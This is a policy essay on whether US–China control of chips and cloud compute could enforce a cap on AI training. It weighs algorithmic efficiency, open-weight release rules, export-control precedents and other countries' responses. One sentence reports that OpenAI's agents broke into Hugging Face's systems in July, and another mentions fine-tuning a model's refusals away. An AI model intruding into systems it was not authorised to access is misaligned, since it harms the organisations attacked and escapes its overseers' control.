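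The United States and China also can't control all the chips needed to run the copies, because many are already in other countries. By the earlier estimate, those countries have computing power equal to about 3.6 million H100s, enough to run 225,000 copies of a model that needs 16 chips. Most of those chips are busy with other work, but a determined group needs only 16 to run one copy.

Barnett therefore recommends that governments act before anyone trains a dangerous model. MIRI's scheme would let people keep running today's models, which the scheme's designers consider safe enough. If a catastrophically dangerous model got out, governments would have to monitor every small cluster that could run it, and Barnett thinks this may be prohibitively difficult.

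### How quickly the need for computing falls

A fixed cap also weakens as better training methods and data let developers reach the same ability with less computing. Estimates of how much less vary enormously.

The usual older figure, based on models from 2012 to 2023, is a threefold fall each year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two to six times, citing a 2024 study. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single scale of ability using their scores on 38 tests. They then assumed that a model's ability *C* depends on its training computing *F* by

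*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*,

where *k* measures how much extra computing helps and *b* reflects the quality of the methods and data. Three generations of Meta's Llama models gave an average *k* of 0.168. Among the leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The computing needed for a given ability therefore fell by a factor of

e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

each year. The weak point is *k*, which comes from only 12 models. Depending on which Llama generation they used, Ho and his co-authors got anything from no improvement to a 50-fold fall.

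Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of ten each year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. The highest estimate is in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which tracks the least computing any model has used to reach each level of ability and measures how fast that record fell. The median is 16 times a year and a weighted average is 60, though the post's forecast for the following year is 20. These figures describe catching up with abilities that a leader already has, which is what most countries outside a deal would be doing. They may be too high, because developers often train newer models to do well on the tests.

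The table shows the effect each rate would have over three years. The middle columns start from a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today, and the last column from one that takes 10²⁴.

| Yearly fall | Fall over three years | 10²⁶ FLOP becomes | H100s for a 90-day run | 10²⁴ FLOP becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 27 times | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 1,200 | 3.7 × 10²² |
| 6 times | 216 times | 4.6 × 10²³ | 150 | 4.6 × 10²¹ |
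| 10 times | 1,000 times | 10²³ | 32 | 10²¹ |
| 16 times | 4,096 times | 2.4 × 10²² | 8 | 2.4 × 10²⁰ |
| 60 times | 216,000 times | 4.6 × 10²⁰ | 1, in about two weeks | 4.6 × 10¹⁸ |

Even in the first row, work that once needed $1 billion worth of chips needs only about $36 million worth. If efficiency improves tenfold each year, the two governments would have to lower a cap of 10²⁶ to 10²³ after three years to keep the same abilities out of reach, and they would have to look for groups of 32 chips. In the last row, supply controls no longer make a difference.

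I don't expect the projections in the lower rows to come true under a deal, if only because they assume today's pace continues for three years while the leaders make no progress.

Some of the measured progress also came from training runs getting larger. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) traces most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 to the switch to the transformer (the design behind today's language models) and a better balance between a model's size and its training data. Both help more in larger runs. In one comparison, the transformer needed 6 times less computing than an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* calculates that with a fixed, very small amount of computing, efficiency doubled about every 13 months instead of every 8. An outsider who can't get more chips would therefore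 miss some of the gains, though the experiments behind these findings were tiny compared with a modern training run.

A deal would also leave followers with fewer new models to distil and methods to imitate. But progress can come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computing needed by a factor of seven, equal to about two years' progress at the older rate. A similar jump after the deal began could undermine the cap before the governments could lower it.

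### How soon open models catch up

Anyone who downloads a model instead of training one must wait after a closed model's release for an open one to match it. In October 2025, Epoch AI put this lag at three months on its Capabilities Index, and by May 2026 it had grown to four months.

The lag in hacking ability seems longer. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026. It did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February on short tasks, and about as well as Opus 4.5 from the previous November in longer simulated attacks. AISI therefore estimated a lag of four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for earlier open models. Epoch AI's figure for GLM-5.3 in October was six to seven months. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, judged GLM-5.2 probably the best open model for hacking when it came out, but stressed that it was still significantly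 weaker than the strongest closed American models.

If the pattern continued, a dangerous ability that first appeared in a closed model in January would be available in a freely downloadable model by about August. MIRI's researchers expect the next country to need far longer, about two years, to catch up on its own. But the pattern exists only because some companies publish their models' weights, and most of the leading companies that do so are Chinese. Together, the two governments in a US–China deal would have authority over nearly all the companies that matter.

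### What scarce chips would still prevent

Large amounts of computing still matter, even though fine-tuning takes little. The sums above cover only a model's final training run, while developers use most of their computing for experiments. MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now called Z.ai) spend much more on experiments than on final runs, according to Epoch AI. A country that wanted to go beyond the published models would need many more chips than the first table suggests.

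Epoch AI argues that better methods probably can't make up for having a tenth of the leaders' computing power, because the leaders can use the same methods and pay for more experiments. This helps supply controls only while the leaders keep advancing, which they would not do under a cap. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the computing power used in the largest training runs has been growing about fivefold a year. Without a deal, that growth keeps frontier training expensive even as it gets cheaper to reach any given level of ability.

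Large-scale use also takes a lot of hardware. Suppose a service gives 100 million people 10,000 tokens each a day, using a model that does 74 billion operations per token. The service would need about 8,600 H100s if they ran at 10% efficiency, which is low because chips serving users spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. A hacking group that wanted a billion tokens a day would need about nine, or 16 if the model was too big to fit on nine. A chip shortage could therefore stop a country from running millions of AI workers while still leaving it enough for a few dozen AI agents that hack at an expert level.

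Control of computing is therefore best suited to enforcing a cap on the largest new training runs, around 10²⁶ FLOP and above, and limits on very large services. It could enforce such a cap for some years, though the cap would block fewer capabilities each year unless the governments lowered it. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would be much harder to enforce. Supply controls can do almost nothing to limit fine-tuning or the private use of models that are already public.

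### Limits on publishing weights

The United States and China could forbid their own companies to publish models with a dangerous ability under domestic law, without licensing any chips abroad. The rule would have to come early, because models already published could not be recalled.

A cap on training compute would not also prevent the open release of highly capable models. If the computing needed for a given ability falls even threefold a year, a company could match a 10²⁶ FLOP model one year later with about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, stay within the cap, and post the weights online. A release rule should therefore depend on what a model can do in tests, including after someone has tried to fine-tune its refusals away. The pre-release testing that Bessent described in November could be a starting point. But The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports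 that the White House's voluntary reviews of frontier models for cyber risk do not yet cover open models.

A release rule has drawbacks, because researchers, small companies and people defending computer systems rely on open models. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can help to stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article as Delangue, replies that attackers can change tactics within a week, but hospitals can't. China would also give up more than the United States, whose companies mostly keep their best weights private, so it might reasonably ask for something in exchange.

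Closed weights can leak, too. A thief with a fast connection could copy a terabyte of weights in a few hours, so a ban on publishing weights would have to come with much better security at the companies that hold them.

The release rule also would not bind a company in Paris or Seoul. Such a company could train a model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1 with about 1,300 H100s in 90 days and publish it lawfully. To prevent this by controlling chips, the US and China would have to limit buyers to far fewer chips than ordinary businesses buy. They would do better to persuade the French or South Korean government to adopt the same rule.

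## How other countries respond when supply is used as pressure

The French or South Korean government would be easier to persuade if it didn't also fear that Washington and Beijing might one day cut off its chips. The argument's sixth premise, durability, is that the two governments can use their control of computing without losing it. But when they refuse one buyer, the others hear about it, and some may start looking for a supply that nobody can cut off.

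### Hubs and the states that control them

The best-known theory of this kind of power is weaponized interdependence, a term from the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019). They argued that many global networks have a few hubs that almost everyone has to go through. Earlier writers had mostly expected economic ties to discourage coercion, because each side could hurt the other. Drezner (2020) defines the term in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* as a condition in which an actor can exploit its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage over others.

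Their main example is SWIFT, the messaging service that banks use to arrange international payments. About 500 firms in 22 countries used it in 1977. Each bank that joined made the service more useful to others, and by 2016 it served about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries. The banks wanted cheap, reliable messages and did not plan to create a tool for coercion.

A state with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison where one guard could observe every inmate. It can also cut others off from the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect. In 2012, for example, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks to comply with European sanctions.

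To use a hub as pressure, a state needs suitable laws and agencies as well as authority over the hub. Farrell and Newman show this by comparing finance with the internet. In finance, the US Treasury has a sanctions office and the legal powers to go with it, so the United States and its allies could both monitor other countries and cut them off. On the internet, US agencies collected enormous amounts of data from domestic companies but had no comparable way to make those companies shut another country out. The European Union had authority over SWIFT, which is headquartered near Brussels, but it lacked an agency like the Treasury's sanctions office and could use its authority only when every member government agreed.

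#### Chips and cloud computing as hubs

Chip production has even fewer hubs than banking. Only TSMC and a few other companies can make the parts of an advanced accelerator, and a customer they refuse can't simply order from someone else. But SWIFT, like the CFC trade, resembles rented computing more than chips, because chips keep working after they are sold.

The panopticon effect also works better for rented computing, because a cloud company sees how much its customers use, while a chipmaker may know only who bought the chips. BIS gives officials more information through the foundries' questionnaires and the suppliers' monthly reports. Monitoring may also stay effective longer than cutting off supply, because a customer whose supplier only reports its purchases still gets its chips. But monitoring can provoke a backlash, as when Edward Snowden's 2013 revelations about American surveillance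 caused an uproar abroad and forced Washington to accept some limits.

The United States clearly has the institutions to block chip exports, since BIS has licensed exports for decades. Its power over rented computing looks more like its power over the internet, because American cloud companies can give the government plenty of information, but its authority to license their service is in doubt. China also has the legal powers to block chip exports, but has never had to enforce them on foreign-made goods.

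Farrell and Newman also note that states sharing authority over the hubs may have to work together to use them. A joint US–China scheme would be one example, though it would not include the Dutch, Japanese, South Korean and Taiwanese hubs.

The United States has since come under this kind of pressure too. *The Weaponized World Economy*, a 2025 essay by Farrell and Newman, dates the true start of the age of weaponized interdependence to June 2025, when Washington announced a framework deal with China. By then, Chinese limits on rare earths had interrupted supplies to American manufacturers. The essay describes the United States as learning what it is like when the countries it has pressured do the same to it.

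### How pressure could wear out the control

The backlash argument is that pressure on one country shows others how dependent they are, so they invest in alternatives, and the hub loses its position as customers switch. Vladimir Putin made this argument in 2014, after Western governments had discussed cutting Russia off from SWIFT, saying that the Americans were "cutting the branch they are sitting on".

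Invented numbers can illustrate when a country would take the second step. Suppose a country earns $2 billion a year from its data centres and sees a 5% chance each year that a chip cutoff will eliminate that income. Its expected loss is $100 million a year. An independent chip supply would cost an extra $3 billion a year, so the country does nothing. Then the United States and China cut off its neighbour, and it raises its estimate to 25%. Its expected loss rises to $500 million a year, which is still too little to justify the expense.

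But most of the cost of a chip industry is fixed, so several countries can share it. Ten countries in the same position would together expect to lose $1 billion a year before their neighbour is punished and $5 billion a year afterwards, which is more than the project costs. The number of countries that feel threatened at once may therefore matter more than how badly the two powers treat any one of them.

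The third step often fails. After President Trump left the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018 and restored sanctions, Britain, France and Germany created INSTEX, a payment channel meant to let European companies trade with Iran without American banks. It completed one transaction before its owners closed it in 2023. European companies cared far more about their American business than about trade with Iran, so few wanted to be seen using it.

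China's plan for self-sufficiency was already three years old when Washington cut off the Chinese telecoms company ZTE in 2018. The cut-off surely made self-sufficiency more urgent, but it is a weaker example than Farrell and Newman suggested when they wrote that China seemed to reconsider its reliance on foreign chipmakers afterward.

### Satellites without American parts

American satellite controls have a longer record. In the mid-1990s two Chinese rockets failed while carrying American-built satellites, and the manufacturers, Hughes and Loral, allegedly helped the Chinese find the causes. Congress worried that the same advice could improve Chinese missiles. In 1998 it voted to put commercial satellites back under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the State Department's rules for exporting weapons, from 1999.

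These rules applied to any foreign satellite with even one controlled American part, and they kept such satellites from being launched on Chinese rockets. In 2002 the French company Alcatel Space began advertising an "ITAR-free" satellite with no such parts. A Chinese rocket launched the first one in April 2005.

American satellite manufacturers lost market share, but estimates of how much differ. The Los Angeles Times' *Satellite-Export Curbs Hurting U.S. Makers, Study Says* reported that their share fell 30 percentage points in 2000, to 45%. Via Satellite's *ITAR* (2008) cited industry figures of 61% for 2000 and 41% for 2005. The Space Review gave an average of 83% before the change and 50% after it, and Breaking Defense cited a drop from about 70% to under 30% by 2008. The sources probably counted different things, such as orders, launches or revenue. Space Foundation's *ITAR and the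 U.S. Space Industry* (2019) warns that the total effect of the controls is hard to measure and that much of the evidence has been anecdotal.

#### Did the controls cause the decline?

Hoffner (2020), in *The Myth of “ITAR-Free”*, argues that the controls got too much of the blame for the decline. The dot-com crash and the 2001 recession hit American satellite companies at about the same time. Europe and China were also building up their space industries for their own reasons, including to develop satellite navigation systems to rival GPS. The strongest evidence against the usual account is that studies of the decline tend to stop at 2008, after which the American share recovered. By 2013 it had reached 69%, higher than before the controls, even though they were still in force.

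Hoffner adds that the industry records a satellite's revenue when it is launched, at least three years after the customer orders it. He therefore questions comparisons with the late 1990s, because customers had ordered many of the satellites launched then years earlier, also under ITAR. But the delay also supports the argument that the controls hurt American sales. Satellites launched between 2002 and 2005, when the American share was 41%, would mostly have been ordered from about 1999 to 2002, just after the controls tightened. The crash happened in those years too, so we can't use the market figures to separate its effect from that of the controls.

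The delay also explains a mistaken forecast. Via Satellite's *Recovering from ITAR Possibly Tough for U.S. Satellite Industry* (2011) reported doubts among analysts and executives that the buyers would ever come back, but many of the satellites behind the record share of 2013 were probably on order by then.

Surveys of the companies give more direct evidence, though companies that dislike a rule have a reason to exaggerate its cost. In a 2007 government study that Hoffner describes, companies attributed $2.35 billion in lost foreign sales from 2003 to 2006 to licensing problems. This was about 17% of the industry's foreign sales but only 1% of its total revenue, because the US government bought so much. In a later survey, 257 companies said the controls had led foreign customers to design out American products or avoid buying them.

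The European alternative was less independent than its makers had claimed. A State Department investigation found that the best-selling "ITAR-free" model had contained controlled American parts all along, because some American suppliers had neglected to get licences. Thales Alenia Space, which took over the ITAR-free line from Alcatel, had dropped it by 2013. Europe had a mature space industry and a strong commercial motive, but its engineers still failed to remove every American component. Doing without American technology in an advanced chip factory would be far harder.

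The controls did more lasting damage in two ways. Chinese operators switched from satellites covered by the American rules to European ones, according to The Space Review. Foreign companies also learned to make their own components. Rick Fleeter, a small-satellite engineer, told Via Satellite in 2008 that nobody would have developed their own star trackers or radios if the United States had been a more open supplier.

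In 2014 the United States moved commercial satellites back to the Commerce Department's looser rules, while keeping the ban on sales to China. Hoffner thinks falling government space budgets were one reason, but also reports that some congressional staff found the ITAR-free satellites the most compelling argument for reform. If they were right, lobbying in Washington about the threat of foreign competition weakened the controls, even though hardly anyone was selling ITAR-free satellites by then.

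### Protests against the AI Diffusion Rule

The AI Diffusion Rule drew a similar response. On the day it was published in January 2025, the European Commission said it was concerned about the limits on some EU member states. Poland and the Baltic countries were among those left out of the favoured group, despite their strong support for American security policy. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* predicted that they would be bitter about being left out.

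Companies objected even more loudly. Oracle's planned $6.5 billion investment in Malaysia would probably have put it over the rule's limit for a single country, and one of its executives attacked the rule in a series of blog posts. In ChinaTalk's *AI Diffusion Export Controls*, the researcher Lennart Heim said that export controls had never met such a public backlash. He wasn't sure whether the companies were facing real losses or trying their luck with a new administration. Another guest, Jimmy Goodrich, pointed out that industries routinely oppose new regulation and then live with it, as carmakers did with seat belts.

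The Commerce Department itself complained about second-tier status, which suggests that the protests may have helped end the rule. But nobody found out how the countries in that tier would have adapted.

CSIS thought the greatest danger was a slow drift away from American control. Countries in the middle group might jointly build less advanced AI technology that was good enough for their needs, rather than submit or turn to China. This is the ten-country calculation in practice, and the rule did a lot to create the coalition by sorting most of the world into one group. The rule also exempted published weights from its export controls, so a country that resented asking permission to share its model could publish it instead. A two-party deal with the same exemption would encourage open releases, which supply controls can't undo.

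The rule would have eased restrictions for some countries in the middle group and tightened them for others. Some countries in the Middle East and Central Asia had needed a licence for every advanced chip, and the rule would have let them buy modest numbers without one. Malaysia had needed no licences and was planning about 3.5 gigawatts of data centres by 2027, up from 0.1 in 2023, so the same terms threatened its plans.

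### Five governments in November 2026

BIS issued the November 2026 rule without first asking for comments (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). So the governments of the five listed countries learned the terms only when they were about to take effect.

The first responses from four Southeast Asian governments were cautious. Singapore's government said it did not condone companies using their association with the country to get around other countries' laws, and that it was discussing the details with American officials (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). Thailand's vice minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, said her government was prepared for the rule and would look more closely at data centres. "We don't want to be a hub for transshipment of these goods," she said. Indonesia was reviewing the rule and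 asking companies how it might affect investment. Malaysia had begun checking, three days before the announcement, whether companies had lawfully re-exported chips brought into the country.

Brazil seems to have been the most surprised. Its government set up a task force to measure the effects, according to Exame's *Por que o Brasil entrou na lista dos EUA* (2026). BIS cited a higher-than-normal risk of diversion for all five countries, but The Brazilian Report complained in *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) that BIS never explained why Brazil was on the list. The newsletter's best guess at the reason was a data centre for TikTok in the port of Pecém.

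None of these first responses was defiant, which suggests that pressure on a few countries works quite well in the short run. The five have good reasons to cooperate, since BIS considers their cooperation when it decides on licences. A country that tolerates evasion also risks restrictions on other kinds of chips and a worse ranking in the American export control system, according to Diario de Pernambuco's *EUA restringem exportação de chips de IA para o Brasil* (2026). The five have little reason to form a bloc while each can hope to do better than the others, and Singapore has already begun talks about trusted access for its companies.

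Pressure may even make future enforcement easier. Thailand has not fully implemented its export control system, and Indonesia has no dedicated one, according to CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia's AI ambitions*. Experts told CNA that the rule could push both countries to improve their laws. A two-party deal would also need those improvements to keep chips where suppliers had sent them.

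But a few days of polite statements are weak evidence that cooperation will last. A government that had just decided to build its own chip supply would still have strong reasons to stay on good terms with Washington for the next ten years.

#### The exemption for American companies

If a Brazilian cloud company and Amazon each want 1,000 advanced chips for a data centre in São Paulo, the Brazilian company must apply for a licence and wait, while Amazon is exempt. ABES, an association of about 2,000 Brazilian software and technology companies, told Exame that this could make competition unequal.

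The exemption makes some sense as a control because the US government can give Amazon orders directly. Moving computing from Brazilian to American companies therefore lets the government monitor more of it and cut more of it off. The exemption also lets Brazilian users keep renting the computing they need. An adviser to AI companies told CNA that "the ambition to be the place where the computing sits" suffers. Telecoms companies, research institutes and national AI projects that want to own their chips are among the hardest hit.

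Other governments may stop believing the security argument for export controls if the rules favor US companies, as the AI Diffusion Rule did. A single approval would have let Microsoft build in many countries, while G42, an Emirati company, would have needed a separate approval for each.

A US–China deal that exempted both powers' companies would look much worse, as if the two had divided the world's cloud market between them in the name of safety. The two governments could avoid this by making American and Chinese operators meet the same licence conditions as everyone else. Officials would then have more applications to process, and both governments would lose a convenient way to draw computing into their own jurisdictions. These drawbacks seem small, though, given that the scheme needs other countries' cooperation.

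#### Companies caught between two powers

Southeast Asian companies have tried to serve American and Chinese customers at once. Greg Poling, a researcher at CSIS, summarised Washington's message for Okun and Viterale as saying that a company that wants the best American chips "can't have Chinese customers, period". But China could use its counter-sanctions law to punish a company for following American rules. Beijing has also retaliated against companies for their governments' decisions. For instance, South Korean businesses suffered in China after their government accepted an American missile defence system.

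Uncertainty about chip supply holds up projects even before anyone refuses a licence, because banks won't finance a data centre without knowing when the chips will arrive. CNA reports that lenders had put some deals in Malaysia on hold before the rule came out.

A joint deal could help these companies. A Malaysian data centre could serve both Tencent and Microsoft if both stayed below the training cap, and it would face one set of conditions instead of two that conflict. Governments in the region have said for years that they don't want to choose sides, and they might accept a fairly strict limit on training if it meant they didn't have to.

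### When the two powers act together

If China joined the controls, a country that resented American terms could no longer threaten to turn to Huawei. Joint control should therefore be harder to resist in the short run than any of the supply pressure described above.

US leverage over its allies might not last as long as its leverage over China. Farrell and Newman, following Drezner, think the United States is most likely to lose its position if its allies defect, because they already control important hubs or could credibly build their own. They were writing mainly about European banking, but the argument fits allied chip suppliers even better. These countries would still need years to replace American tools and design software, but they would start with far more than China had when it began.

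Farrell and Newman explain that the allies have put up with American pressure so far because they share values and interests with the United States and have gained more from its control of the networks than they have lost. Many also see that control as protection against rivals such as China. A joint US–China deal would weaken each of these reasons. Japan protects itself when it limits exports to keep China behind, but it may question what it would gain by limiting its own AI companies on terms set partly in Beijing.

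Applying the same cap to every country would be fairer than using a list of five countries, but it would also give every country outside the deal the same grievance at the same time. The United States and China might keep control more easily by dealing with countries separately, though this would invite complaints of arbitrary treatment like Brazil's.

#### The complaint about fairness

Some people argue that most countries lose nothing from a cap on the largest training runs, because they were never going to attempt one. When defenders of the AI Diffusion Rule used this argument, CSIS pointed out that telling a country it was never going to win is quite different from telling it "you are not allowed to try".

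The complaint is stronger against the United States and China under this deal, because they would keep the best existing models for themselves. But the deal would also stop their own companies from building more capable ones, which no American chip control has done. That makes the cap easier to justify to countries such as Brazil than one that exempted American and Chinese companies.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty shows that an unequal arrangement can last a long time. It let only five countries keep nuclear weapons, which India denounced as nuclear apartheid. In 2017, 122 countries, tired of waiting for the five to disarm, voted for a separate treaty banning the weapons. Yet nearly every country remains in the older treaty, and only North Korea has announced its withdrawal. Most of the others valued having their neighbours bound by the same limits, and this could also help a cap on AI last.

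### Chips, models or a vote

The two powers could also offer other countries benefits for accepting the limits. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty promised its members help with peaceful nuclear energy, and the Montreal Protocol set up a fund for developing countries. The equivalents for AI would be computing power, access to models and some influence over the rules.

Many governments want computing power most, but a reward of chips as large as the Diffusion Rule's national limit would be enough to break the training cap. The suppliers could rent out computing power instead, since they can cut off access, but a country that fears being cut off will value it less for that reason. A reasonable compromise might be to deliver chips in instalments, each depending on inspection of the last.

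A fixed allowance also gets less generous over time, because the same computing power becomes a smaller share of the world's total. CSIS calculated that a limit of about 50,000 H100s would have allowed some 22,000 B200s, or 13,000 chips of the generation after that. Members would be less likely to feel cheated if their allowances grew with world supply.

Access to good models would cost the two powers less, and would give hospitals, schools and businesses most of what they want from AI. But a member could lose access to a closed model overnight, as foreign users did when the US government restricted Anthropic's models in June. Published weights are a more credible gift because nobody can take them back. The two powers could safely publish only models that would not be dangerous even if someone altered them.

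A vote matters more to countries that could otherwise build their own supply, such as South Korea or France. They can afford chips but would resent having no say over the terms. Under the Montreal Protocol, parties that can't reach consensus can vote to tighten the limits on chemicals it already controls. The vote must pass by two-thirds, including a majority of developing countries and a majority of the rest. An AI deal could similarly require the consent of the United States, China and most other members. But a training cap might have to fall every year as methods improve, and a few reluctant governments could delay that. The members could agree on a schedule of reductions in advance and vote only on whether to depart from it.

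None of these offers would be worth much if a member expected to lose its chips over a trade dispute or a vote at the United Nations. The United States and China could each promise to supply any member that kept to the cap, even if the other had stopped. A country that had quarrelled with Washington about tariffs could then buy from Huawei for permitted work, while a country that broke the cap could buy from neither side. Both governments would be giving up some of their power over other countries to protect the rest of it, and so far both have preferred not to commit themselves.
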